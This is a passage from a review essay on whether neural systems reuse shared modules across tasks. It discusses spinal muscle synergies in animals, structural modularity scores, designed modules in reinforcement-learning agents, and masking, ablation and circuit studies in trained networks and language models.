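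Bizzi and Cheung cite an experiment in which Overduin and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys. Factorizing the evoked muscle activity gave synergies that matched those from natural reaching and grasping. In frogs, according to Caggiano and colleagues, Saltiel's group later reproduced the muscle patterns of locomotion by combining NMDA-evoked synergies in sequence. Stimulation can therefore produce muscle patterns that animals also use. But the evoked and natural patterns came from the same limbs, whose mechanics can make muscle activity similar however the nervous system controls it. A match also does not show that natural movement depends on the stimulated neurons.

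Recording neurons during movement gives more direct evidence. In frogs, Hart and Giszter found neurons in the middle layers of the spinal cord whose firing was related to the activation of whole synergies rather than individual muscles. To identify the muscles a neuron may influence, researchers average each muscle's EMG around the moments when the neuron fires. A brief rise a few milliseconds later suggests that the neuron excites that muscle. The sizes of these rises across all the muscles make up the neuron's muscle field.

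*State-dependent neural representations of muscle synergies in the spinal cord* (He, Salmas and colleagues, 2025) describes how Takei and colleagues used this method on two monkeys performing a precision grip. They recorded interneurons that connect directly to motor neurons. The neurons' muscle fields formed three clusters, which matched the synergies extracted from the monkeys' EMG. The average firing of neurons with similar muscle fields also roughly followed the changing strengths of the synergies, with an R² of 0.61 (1 would be a perfect match).

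These results are harder to explain by mechanics alone because the muscle fields come from the timing of individual neurons' spikes, and the monkeys were moving voluntarily. However, the monkeys were tested on only one task, a precision grip. Groups of neurons matched the synergies of that grip, but the results don't show whether those neurons would play the same role when the monkey climbed or reached for food.

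### One neuron, several synergies

He and colleagues tested whether a neuron keeps the same muscle field when the activity around it changes. They recorded 13 spinal interneurons and six leg muscles in nine anaesthetised mice while activating excitatory neurons with light. They first used just enough light to make a muscle contract, then increased it by 20 to 50 percent, and finally lit two parts of the cord at once. In each condition, they moved the light along the cord in steps of 0.2 millimetres.

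He and colleagues found that the synergies changed little between conditions. When they compared the sets extracted from different conditions, 90 percent of the pairs were consistent. But individual neurons were not tied to one synergy, and only 4 of 14 comparisons between a neuron's muscle fields in two conditions met a similar standard. With stronger light, the neuron's new synergy was usually a mixture of its original one and another, while with light on two sites it was usually an entirely different one.

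If these neurons behave the same way during natural movement, two tasks could share synergies and active neurons even though the neurons do different jobs in each task. This would be overlap without reuse at the level of individual neurons, even if a larger circuit supplied the same synergies to both tasks.

He and colleagues propose that these interneurons select or merge synergies, while neurons closer to the muscles hold the more stable patterns. This is plausible because the recorded neurons were at least two connections away from the motor neurons. But attributing a muscle field to one neuron is difficult when light activates many others. On average, the rise in muscle activity began slightly before the recorded neuron fired and lasted about 20 milliseconds, which indicates that other neurons contributed. A neuron's muscle field might therefore change because the light has recruited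 different neighbours, even if the neuron's own connections have the same effect as before. He and colleagues' explanation relies on such recruitment.

The match between neurons and synergies also needs a stricter comparison. Neurons' muscle fields had an average similarity of 0.83 to the closest of the three or four synergies in the same mouse. This was significantly higher than their similarity to the other synergies, but the closest match scores higher by definition. Two lists of six random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average similarity above 0.7, and choosing the best of several lists raises it further. Real synergies often have values near zero, which would lower the chance level, so the baseline should use random patterns with a similar spread of values.

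A neuron's firing rate also did not predict the strength of its matching synergy (R² = 0.025). He and colleagues suggest that the strength may depend on a population of neurons. They cite a proposal by Cheung and Seki that the networks setting the strengths of different synergies overlap and extend over several levels of the motor system. If so, the muscle patterns in W might be separable even if the networks that set c(t) are not. Damage to those networks could then disrupt several synergies together, even though each still had its own muscle pattern.

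### Bending a mouse's leg in mid-jump

*A spinal substrate for modular control of natural behavior* (Nicola, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether a spinal module has the same effect in different circumstances. The researchers trained mice to jump across gaps and studied 36 of the mice. Just before take-off, a burst of activity in the extensor muscles straightened the hip, knee and ankle. A separate burst in the flexor muscles then bent the leg for flight. When the researchers widened the gap from 10 to 20 centimetres, the extensor burst grew but the flexor burst did not.

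When a mouse jumps, its leg might bend in flight simply because of its own momentum. To check, Nicola and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory neurons in one segment of the lower spinal cord, which silenced the leg muscles they were recording. When they did this during propulsion, the mice could not complete the jump. When they did it during flight, the hip and ankle moved abnormally but the knee bent much as usual. The knee's movement could therefore come largely from mechanics, even though it was part of the same coordinated flexion as the hip and ankle movements.

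The researchers next looked for neurons that could produce either burst. In resting mice, they stimulated six types of spinal neuron that had been active during jumping. Activating V3 neurons extended all three joints, and activating dILB6 neurons, a type of excitatory neuron in the upper part of the cord, bent all three. Activating the other four had limited or variable effects that did not resemble the leg movements of a jump.

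They then gave jumping mice a 50-millisecond pulse of light at different moments.

| When the light came on | V3 neurons | dILB6 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | Hip, knee and ankle extended | Hip, knee and ankle bent |
| During propulsion | No change in the leg's movement | Hip and ankle extended less |
| During flight | No change in the leg's movement | Hip, knee and ankle bent more |

Nicola and colleagues suggest that V3 neurons amplify extensor activity in some circumstances. If researchers had stimulated these neurons only at rest, they might have concluded that the neurons drive the leg extension in a jump. Extra stimulation may have had no effect during propulsion because the extensors were already too active, but that would not explain why it had no effect in flight.

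The dILB6 result fits reuse much better, because the same intervention pushed the leg towards flexion in all three situations. Nicola and colleagues describe the neurons as giving access to a ready-made flexion module. They also propose that these neurons coordinate the flight phase of natural jumps, which is a stronger claim. The neurons were active after jumping, but nobody silenced them selectively to see whether the mice could still bend their legs. The experiment that stopped muscle activity inhibited a whole region of the cord, so it cannot show which neurons the jump required.

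Another possibility is that the light triggered a protective reflex, since the leg sometimes moved as if withdrawing from something painful. Pain is an unlikely explanation, because the mice showed no signs of distress, such as licking the paw. But even without pain, a circuit for pulling the leg away from danger could override a jump without contributing to ordinary jumps. Or the mouse might use the same circuit for both withdrawal and flight, which would be a good example of reuse.

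Silencing only the dILB6 neurons during each behaviour could help distinguish these possibilities. If mice used the same module for both, each behaviour should lose a similar part of its flexion. If silencing impaired withdrawal but not flight, the module would be available during jumps but not necessary for them. Even then, another circuit might have taken over, so researchers would also need to check whether a duplicate of the module produced the remaining flexion.

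### Is the muscle the right unit?

All these experiments treat each muscle as one thing to control, but a muscle contains many motor units, each made up of a single motor neuron and the muscle fibres it activates. If the motor neurons supplying one muscle receive different commands, an average EMG signal will hide the differences, and a table W with one row per muscle will be too coarse to represent them.

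In *A single low-dimensional neural component of spinal motor neuron activity*, Cabral, Inglis and colleagues (2025) tested this in people. They placed grids of electrodes on the skin and separated the signals into the activity of individual motor units. Participants pushed against a fixed device with the index finger, ankle or knee, using 5 or 10 percent of their maximum force and trying to make the force follow a wavy line on a screen. From 15 attempts, the researchers chose the first three consecutive attempts with the smallest errors, smoothed the motor units' firing rates and extracted two components.

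One component dominated in every muscle. It explained 81 percent of the variance in the shin muscle, 75 percent in the finger muscle, 56 percent in the outer thigh muscle, and 54 percent when the outer and inner thigh muscles were analysed together. The second component explained at most 14 percent on average. The first component was also more consistent between attempts and correlated more strongly with changes in force (0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.06 to 0.22 for the second). Cabral and colleagues conclude that one dominant shared input drives the changes in force.

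This supports treating the muscle as a unit during a steady push, and perhaps the two thigh muscles as one. But the task required people to vary only one quantity, so an efficient controller would produce one dominant component with or without a fixed synergy. The smoothing also removed changes faster than about 1.8 cycles per second. The evidence for sharing between the thigh muscles is even weaker, because the analysis followed an average of 12 motor units in the outer muscle but only three in the inner one.

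A standard method for choosing the number of components suggested about two for the combined thigh muscles. Cabral and colleagues also cite researchers who found several components in these muscles with different forms of factorization. In some of these analyses, a few motor neurons in one thigh muscle followed the component associated with the other muscle. However, people who received live feedback about their motor units could not control the units in these muscles separately. The extra components might therefore come from reflexes or other spinal circuits rather than from commands a person can vary at will.

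A more demanding test would track the same motor neurons while people changed the direction of the force they applied, then compare slow pushes with rapid movements. If the neurons of one muscle split into the same groups across these tasks, synergies should describe those groups instead of whole muscles. If the groups changed from task to task, neither the muscle nor a fixed subgroup would be a reliable unit for deciding what the tasks share.

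## Looking for modules in a network's wiring, and building them in

Physiologists rarely know how the neurons they record connect to one another, but researchers can read the strength of every connection in a trained network. They can therefore look for modules in the wiring alone, by checking whether the neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Researchers call this property structural modularity.

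### Scoring six neurons

The usual score, Q, compares the connections inside each group with the amount expected by chance:

Q = sum over groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the total strength of all the connections in the network, ignoring whether they excite or inhibit. L is the total strength of the connections inside a group, and d is the sum of its neurons' connection strengths, which counts each connection inside the group twice. L/m is the share of the wiring that lies inside the group, and (d/2m)² is the expected share if the connections joined neurons at random while each neuron kept its total strength.

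Suppose a policy has six neurons: an input, a hidden neuron and an output for doors, and the same for drawers. If the two chains are separate and each of the four connections has a strength of 1, each chain has L = 2 and d = 4. Each chain then contributes 2/4 − (4/8)² = 0.25, so Q is 0.5. Adding a connection from the door input to the drawer's hidden neuron lowers Q to 0.3. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, Q is 0.

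A high Q does not mean that the groups do different jobs, or any job. A strong connection has no effect if the neuron it comes from is never active. The two separate chains could both be copies of the same grasping routine, and Q would still be 0.5.

Reuse can even lower the score. Suppose both inputs feed one shared neuron, which feeds a second shared neuron, which drives both outputs. Treating the two shared neurons as one module, and every other neuron as its own module, gives a Q of −0.2. The best division scores 0.3, but it separates the shared neurons, grouping one with the inputs and the other with the outputs. A module that serves many tasks needs connections to all of them, so a search for high Q may favour duplicates over a shared part.

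### A policy with a module for each direction

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small policies that developed visible modules, then edited the modules to see what each one did.

The policies moved an agent around a grid. In one task, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4×4 grid. In a second, it had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, and a third task was a three-dimensional version of the second. The agent observed the positions of objects relative to itself and received a reward of 1 for reaching the target. Each policy had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and learned a single task.

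Soligo and colleagues gave every neuron a position, with each layer in its own row, and added a penalty for long connections:

penalty = λ × sum over connections of log((distance − 0.95) × |weight| + 1)

Neighbouring rows are a distance of 1 apart, so the penalty is small for a connection straight to the next layer and larger for a diagonal one. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the researchers also regularly swapped the positions of neurons within a layer if this reduced the penalty. Finally, they removed the weakest connections and trained the network further without the penalty.

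To find the modules, Soligo and colleagues started with the Louvain algorithm, which moves neurons between groups to increase Q. It often split what looked like one module into several, partly because connections in these networks only join neighbouring layers. To counter this, they left out the inputs at first and then merged neighbouring groups as long as this raised the sum of two scores. One was isolation, the share of a group's connection strength that stays inside it. The other was the agreement between groups based on wiring and groups based on correlated activity, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement.

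At the strongest penalty in the comparison, their method gave an average isolation of 0.95 and an agreement of 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.38 for the standard algorithm. Some of this advantage arises because the merging step maximises the same two scores. At the weakest penalty, agreement was only 0.24, so wiring was a poor guide to which neurons were active together.

One module handled movement left and right, another handled up and down, and in three dimensions a third handled forward and backward. In the key task, both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key, no matter how strong the penalty was.

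At the penalty where modules emerged, average success fell by 11.4 percent in the two-dimensional obstacle task, 12.5 percent in the three-dimensional one and 0.8 percent in the key task. Training also took 17 percent longer, although the final networks had fewer parameters, by about 90 percent or more. As the penalty increased, the obstacle policies relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, which partly explains their tidier wiring.

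Soligo and colleagues then edited each module's weights and ran the policy for 10,000 episodes. Setting the weights to −50 was meant to disable the module, and reversing their signs was meant to make it give wrong answers. These are the results for one strongly penalised policy in the key task:

| Edit | Moves up or down | Moves left or right | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
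| Up–down module set to −50 | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Left–right module set to −50 | 97% | 3% | 39% |
| Up–down module reversed | 99% | 1% | 14% |
| Left–right module reversed | 1% | 99% | 8% |

This is much better evidence of function than a high Q. The modules separated less cleanly under a weaker penalty, where disabling the left–right module only reduced left–right moves from 50 to 28 percent. Part of the effect may also come from how the researchers drew the modules. Each module includes the output neurons for its own moves, and large negative weights into those outputs could suppress the moves regardless of what the hidden neurons did. Weight masks, which switch off chosen connections, could test the hidden neurons separately.

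Soligo and colleagues also argue that when one module was disabled, the others kept their ability to make decisions, because the share of moves that ended in failure in the obstacle tasks did not increase. But the agent made many more moves. In their three-dimensional example, disabling the forward–backward module made episodes about ten times as long, and the share of episodes without success rose from 23 to 60 percent. The remaining modules may have worked normally, but a low failure rate per move does not establish this.

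The penalty and neuron swapping induced these modules, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning alone produces them. It also does not test reuse across tasks, because each network learned only one task. A next step would be to train one network on both the key and obstacle tasks, then disable its left–right module and check whether the same moves disappear in both tasks. If they disappeared in only one, the network would probably have a duplicate of the module elsewhere.

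### Clusters in ordinary networks

Earlier work looked for groups in networks trained without a penalty on distance. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) divided the neurons of each image classifier into 12 groups. They calculated the share of each group's connection strength that led outside the group, then added up the shares. A lower total means the groups are more separate. The six-neuron policy would score 0 with separate chains, 0.4 with one connection between them, and 1 with every connection present.

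As a negative control, Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and divided the shuffled networks in the same way, because a few very strong weights can create groups by accident.

The results were mixed. Simple networks trained to recognise digits or clothing usually had cleaner groups after training than before. Their groups were often cleaner than those of their shuffled versions too, particularly if training included dropout, which silences random neurons so that the network cannot depend on any one. Small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image, gave less consistent results. A larger one trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs typically had no cleaner groups than its shuffled versions, except with dropout and pruning, the removal of weak connections. But all six large networks trained on the ImageNet photographs, which Filan and colleagues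 took from other researchers, had cleaner groups than nearly all their shuffled versions.

An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), shows how small the effect can be. Every pruned network trained on clothing images had cleaner groups than all 320 of its shuffles, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10 did, and five of those ten had messier groups than all of their shuffles. Even the successful networks were "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

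Filan and colleagues also tried a task that should encourage separate groups. They put two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, so a network could process each half independently before combining them. For comparison, other networks saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. The adding networks stood out more from their shuffled versions than the naming networks did, though their groups were not cleaner in absolute terms. The task therefore seems to influence the wiring. But recognising the left digit and recognising the right one are the same job, so two clean groups here would be duplicates.

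### Wiring costs and changing goals

Experiments with simulated evolution suggest two reasons why modules might form. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks to detect whether an eight-pixel image had an object on both the left and the right. Some runs selected networks only for correct answers, while others also selected for shorter connections.

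After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The best division put the left and right inputs in different groups in 56 percent of runs with the cost, and never without it. Clune and colleagues also looked for pairs of neurons whose outputs matched the correct answers to the left and right questions. They found such pairs in 39 percent of runs with the cost and in none without it, so the change in wiring often, but not always, came with a change in function.

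Unlike Soligo and colleagues' policies, these networks performed better with the penalty. They also adapted faster when the question changed to whether there was an object on either side, taking a median of 3 generations instead of 65. This suggests that they kept their answers for each side and only changed how they combined them. Without the penalty, selection barely favored such networks, because many non-modular ones could also answer perfectly.

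The same study also included a task that does not divide into separate parts, which was to report whether any four pixels were on. The connection cost still raised Q, although to a lower level. A penalty on wiring can therefore produce groups even when the task has no separate parts. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. These models are very simple, however. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, rates Clune and colleagues' simulation as highly abstract and low in structural accuracy, though accurate enough for its purpose.

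The other explanation for modularity is that goals change while their sub-goals stay the same. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that networks evolved a module for each sub-goal when the overall goal kept switching between combinations of the same sub-goals. When the goal stayed constant, even networks that started out modular usually lost their modules.

A later simulation varied the goals by place. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009) evolved logic circuits in four neighbouring populations, each with a different goal. One goal was to report whether x equals y and w equals z, and the others combined similar comparisons in different ways. Without extinctions, the circuits scored 0.16 on a normalised version of Q. When local populations periodically died out and migrants from neighbouring populations replaced them,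 the score rose to 0.40, because modular circuits could adapt quickly to a new goal. In one example, the modular circuit needed 12 logic gates and a non-modular one needed 11.

The modular circuits could contain duplicate modules. A circuit that evolved for the goal above had two separate modules that did the same job, one comparing x with y and the other comparing w with z.

It is unclear how far this applies to an agent that learns many tasks at once. Changing goals favour networks that are easy to rewire, but an agent that practises doors and drawers throughout training never has to rewire itself to switch between them. If its training also doesn't penalise connections, neither explanation gives much reason to expect modules.

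### Giving an agent its modules

Designers can avoid the uncertainty by building the modules themselves. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) labelled each task with a "sketch", a list of named steps. In a game based on Minecraft, for example, making planks and making sticks both began with "get wood". The agent had a small network for each name, which controlled it until the network produced a stop signal and the network for the next step took over. Nobody told the agent what "get wood" meant or rewarded it for getting wood. It had to learn this from the final rewards of all the tasks that included the step.

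The modular agent completed 89 percent of its training tasks, compared with 44 percent for separate policies and 49 percent for one joint policy that received the sketches as input. On two new tasks, with a sketch but no further training, it succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the joint policy. The joint policy also had the sketches, so giving each step its own network made a large difference. The success on new tasks is also evidence that each network did the same job when the networks were combined in new ways.

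Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, split each policy into a task module, which determined what to do, and a robot module, which turned this into commands for a particular arm. They trained three simulated arms to reach for four coloured blocks, leaving out one of the 12 combinations of arm and block. When they joined the modules for the missing combination, the arm finished an average of 0.08 to 0.28 units from the block, compared with 1.65 to 2.41 with the wrong task module. In a harder experiment with drawers, the new combination did not work immediately, but it learned faster than a policy that started from scratch.

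Even a designed module can contain duplicates. Devin and colleagues warn that a robot module may split into different "receptors" for different tasks instead of learning one way to receive instructions. To discourage this, they limited the number of signals between the modules and used dropout. An engineer who builds a single "grasp" module still has to check whether door and drawer tasks use the same connections inside it.

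### Using synergies as the controls

Researchers have also given simulated bodies ready-made muscle synergies. Berg, Caggiano and Kumar (2023), in *SAR*, first let a policy practise a simple task, then extracted 20 synergies from its muscle activity and gave them to a new policy. For a pair of legs with 80 muscles, the new policy could use only the synergies. For a hand with 39 muscles, it could mix them with ordinary commands:

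final command = φ × (command from synergies) + (1 − φ) × (individual muscle commands)

The number φ sets how much the synergies contribute.

With the same total practice, the legs walked 11.7 metres using synergies and 0.8 metres without them. On stairs, hills and other new conditions, policies that trained with the same synergies averaged about 8 metres, compared with 0.5 metres for policies without them. The hand learned to turn 100 objects to a target position with over 70 percent success. Policies without synergies stayed below 20 percent, even when they had the same early practice.

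It is unclear why the synergies helped so much. They may mainly have helped the policies explore, by making coordinated movements likely from the start, and other patterns that activate several muscles together might do the same. The leg synergies cannot have been the components of a finished walking skill, because the practice policy they came from had not learned to walk. The hand policy's advantage did not come from having fewer things to control, because it had to choose 59 numbers at each moment (20 synergy strengths and 39 muscle commands).

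Park, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation*, compared the two kinds of control after much longer training. They filmed one man walking and measured the forces under his feet, then calculated the muscle activity that would reproduce his movement with little effort. Factorizing this activity gave ten synergies per leg. A policy using them had 30 controls for 90 muscles, including ten separate controls for the torso and pelvis.

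The synergies made the simulated walking more like human walking. At a normal speed on level ground, the timing of all eight leg muscles compared stayed within the range seen among 22 people. Under unrestricted control, the timing of five muscles fell outside that range. Across speeds and slopes, seven measurements of joint movement or force had errors more than three times the typical difference between people under the synergy policy, compared with 23 under the unrestricted policy.

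But the unrestricted policy learned faster and earned more reward. Berg and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps partly because their walking policies trained for 3 million steps in total, while Park and colleagues' trained for 75 million. Synergies might help a policy find an acceptable gait quickly but prevent it from finding the one that earns the most reward. The two studies also used different bodies and rewards, so the comparison is only suggestive.

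The more humanlike movements also don't show that people store these ten synergies. The synergies came from human walking, which made the policy more likely to resemble it. Park and colleagues also estimated them by minimising effort, and de Rugy and colleagues' simulated wrist showed that this calculation can produce synergies without a modular controller.

Results like these show that modules can help an agent, but they don't show that agents develop modules on their own. If anything, the large gains in the policy-sketch and SAR experiments suggest that the unrestricted policies had not found equally useful modules in the same amount of training. Building in synergies guarantees shared muscle patterns, but it doesn't guarantee sharing within the network that sets the strengths of those patterns.

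## Masking and ablating parts of trained networks

Researchers can use a network's wiring to identify possible modules, but they have to change a module to find out what it does. Even a complete recording of the network's activity is not enough. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) gives a minimal example of two recurrent networks (networks whose units feed back into one another over time) that produce identical activity, although only one has a connection from unit y to unit x. The connection has no effect while y stays at zero, but disturbing y changes x in the network that has the connection and not in the other.

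The simplest intervention is ablation, which usually means setting a part's output to zero. Zero can be an abnormal value, though, so later layers might fail because the input is unusual and not because they have lost information they depend on. Replacing the output with its average over many examples reduces this problem.

Activation patching replaces a part's activation with the one it had on a different input. Suppose the handle is on the left in one run and on the right in another. If copying one part's activation from the first run into the second makes the robot arm reach left, that part carries information about the handle's position.

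A weight mask is a list of ones and zeros that determines which weights the network keeps. Researchers can train the mask to find a small set of weights that still performs a chosen function.

### Necessary, sufficient, consistent, specific

A part is necessary for a task if performance falls without it, and sufficient if the network can do the task with that part alone. For example, *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* tested necessity by silencing each cluster of neurons in turn, and sufficiency by leaving only one cluster active at a time. A part is consistent if it matters across different examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than others.

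None of these properties is the same as reuse. Suppose a researcher finds and removes the parts of a robot policy needed to grip a door handle.

| What doors and drawers share | Opening a drawer | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| One grasping routine | Fails because the gripper stays open | Works |
| No routine, because each has its own copy | Works | Works |
| The same units, which do another job for drawers | Fails in another way, such as an unsteady wrist | Works |
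| General machinery, such as image processing | Fails | Fails |

The arm fails to open the drawer in three of the four cases, so a drop in its success rate is weak evidence of a shared skill. Researchers also need to know how the arm fails and whether it can still do unrelated tasks. They should not require every part to be specific to a single task, since a shared grasping routine would be necessary for both doors and drawers.

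Removing a part may also have no visible effect if a duplicate takes over, as might happen in the mouse's spinal cord.

### Two sums in one network

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used learned masks to test whether a network that needs the same function twice will use the same weights for it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network on the whole problem, then freeze its weights.
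2. Give each weight a probability of staying in the network, starting at 0.9.
3. Repeatedly draw a random set of weights to keep, and run the network on one function only. Adjust the probabilities to reduce its errors, with a penalty that pushes every probability down unless the function needs that weight.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5 and set the rest to zero.

The mask can only keep a weight or remove it. If it could also rescale weights, training the mask might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. Csordás and colleagues masked weights instead of units because they regard units as wires, which two functions can share even if separate weights do the computing for each.

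In the main test of reuse, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each sum had its own input and output units. The researchers tried a feedforward network, which passes activity in one direction, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time because it could not use the same weights for two sums at once.

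After training a mask on a + b, they also tested its inverse, which removes every weight in the mask and keeps the others.

| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Everything else | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Random guessing would give the right answer 1 percent of the time. The network's failure at a + b without the mask's weights reveals little about its hidden layers, because the mask also contains the connections to that sum's own inputs and outputs. Its almost perfect performance on c + d is more informative. The network could do the second sum without any of the weights that were enough for the first, so it had learned addition twice. An LSTM that received the pairs one after the other, and so had no reason to compute both sums at once, gave much the same result.

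This is the clearest demonstration of duplication in a trained network so far in this comparison. However, a mask shows what a set of weights can do alone, not how the full network divides the work. A network with two adders that normally computed both sums together might also still work after one was removed.

A companion experiment reversed the arrangement by having the network add or multiply two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. This time the masks overlapped more in the input and output layers and less in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that whether two functions share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are.

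They suggest the obstacle is routing. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, then send each answer to the right output. An ordinary network has to do this with the same kind of weights that do the arithmetic, and learning addition a second time may be easier. The robot arm could face the same difficulty if information about doors and drawers reached different parts of its network.

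Another experiment suggests that spare capacity also matters. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then gave it a series of new tasks that used the same images with the pixels scrambled differently each time. Relearning the first layer would have been enough to undo each scrambling, so they let the network relearn that layer for every task and froze the later weights that earlier tasks used. The network still shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. The tasks did share the later layers when the researchers started each new mask with a strong preference for weights already in use, so a shared solution was available but training did not reach it without that preference.

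Duplication can also occur within a single task. In the SCAN dataset, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a small transformer on all kinds of command, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" was never combined with other words. The masked networks did badly on the missing combinations, although the same rules governed the commands they could still follow. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping. The researchers inferred that the networks had learned separate patterns for particular combinations rather than one rule for "twice".

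### A shared memory for many tasks

The evidence for reuse is stronger in recurrent networks trained on many related tasks. Yang and colleagues found that silencing one cluster of units in such a network impaired only the tasks that involved a particular computation. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated why.

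They trained networks on 15 tasks based on animal experiments. In MemoryPro, the network is shown a direction and, after a delay, has to respond in the same direction. In MemoryAnti, it has to respond in the opposite direction. A separate "rule" input indicates the current task.

Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are activity states that don't change while the input is constant. During the delay, the fixed points in these tasks formed a ring, with each direction at a different place on it. Activity that started near one of these places settled there, so the ring acted as a memory of the direction. They call such a structure a dynamical motif, a recurring pattern of activity that performs a particular computation.

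To test whether two tasks used the same motif, the researchers changed the rule input in small steps from one task's value to the other's and tracked the fixed points. They counted the motif as shared if the points moved smoothly and their stability did not change. The test is better at finding shared motifs than at ruling them out, because fixed points that change abruptly along one path between the two rules could still change smoothly along another.

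They then silenced clusters of units. One cluster was especially active when the network responded after a delay, and silencing it impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the ring of fixed points normally rotates at the end of the delay into a position where it can affect the outputs. Silencing the cluster disrupted this rotation in both tasks but hardly changed activity while the network observed the direction. This is strong evidence of reuse, because removing the same units caused the same fault in two tasks. But the boundaries between clusters were partly arbitrary, and for two kinds of memory the researchers had to silence a pair of neighbouring clusters together.

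It is not obvious why these networks shared a memory when Csordás and colleagues' networks did not share an adder. Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs even in networks nearly ten times as large, so spare capacity cannot fully explain the difference. The position of the outputs seems more important. All 15 tasks used the same output units, whereas the two sums had separate ones. Some of the 15 tasks had separate inputs, and the networks had different clusters for two types of stimulus, but both types led to the same ring for memory. A shared output may therefore be enough to encourage sharing in the steps just before it.

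### Removing directions instead of units

Silencing units works best when each module has its own units. Driscoll and colleagues found this arrangement in networks whose units could have only positive activations. In networks with tanh units, whose activations can also be negative, the tasks had a similar organisation, but it did not line up with individual units.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measured how much this affects ablation results. They chose two tasks with no computation in common, one requiring a response opposite to a stimulus and the other a choice between a strong and a weak stimulus. Their score is high when removing one part harms only the first task and removing another part harms only the second, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation.

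Ablating units gave a score of 0.59 in a network with positive units but 0.00 in a tanh network, and a researcher might have concluded that the tanh network had no modules. Saha and colleagues then learned a rotation of the tanh network's activity, removed a set of directions instead of units, and rotated the remaining activity back. The tanh network's score rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the directions did not have to be at right angles.

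The three-muscle problem from factorization also arises here, because the same activity can look modular or not depending on the choice of axes. More freedom to choose the axes also makes some separation easier to find, but these scores came from ablations on data that the researchers had not used to learn the rotation. The scores show that the two tasks have separable parts, but they cannot show reuse because the tasks had nothing to share.

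### From shared heads to circuits

Researchers who study language models usually look for a circuit, a small set of network components that causes a particular behaviour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model must complete a sentence such as "Robert gave a ring to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. In the second, it reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them.

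Patching identified a similar process in both tasks. Some attention heads detect a repeated word, others use this to direct attention, and "mover" heads copy the chosen word to the output. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 attention heads, or 78 percent. But the heads that keep the movers from attending to the wrong words, which are essential in the name task, produced a noisy and unhelpful signal in the colour task. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the name circuit, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent, and the later heads changed as the name circuit predicted. This successful prediction is better evidence of reuse than the 78 percent overlap, because it shows that part of the circuit works the same way in both tasks.

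Two tasks were too few to show whether such sharing is special. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of knowledge questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. It used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

They paired each of 1,000 questions per task with a slightly altered one that had a different answer. Patching every part separately would have taken too long, so they used two approximations. Both start from the difference between a part's activations on the two questions. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) multiplies this difference by how sensitive the answer is to the activation, averaged over several points between the two questions. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the sensitivity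 with a score that divides credit for the answer among the parts of each layer.

The circuit for one example was the highest-scoring 10 percent of parts. The circuit for the task contained the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. Li and Subramani built these circuits first from whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and then separately from the individual neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. Each model had 234 to 1,188 components and more than 229,000 neurons.

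They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. For necessity, they set the task's circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random set of the same size and mixture of parts. For specificity, they calculated a gap:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

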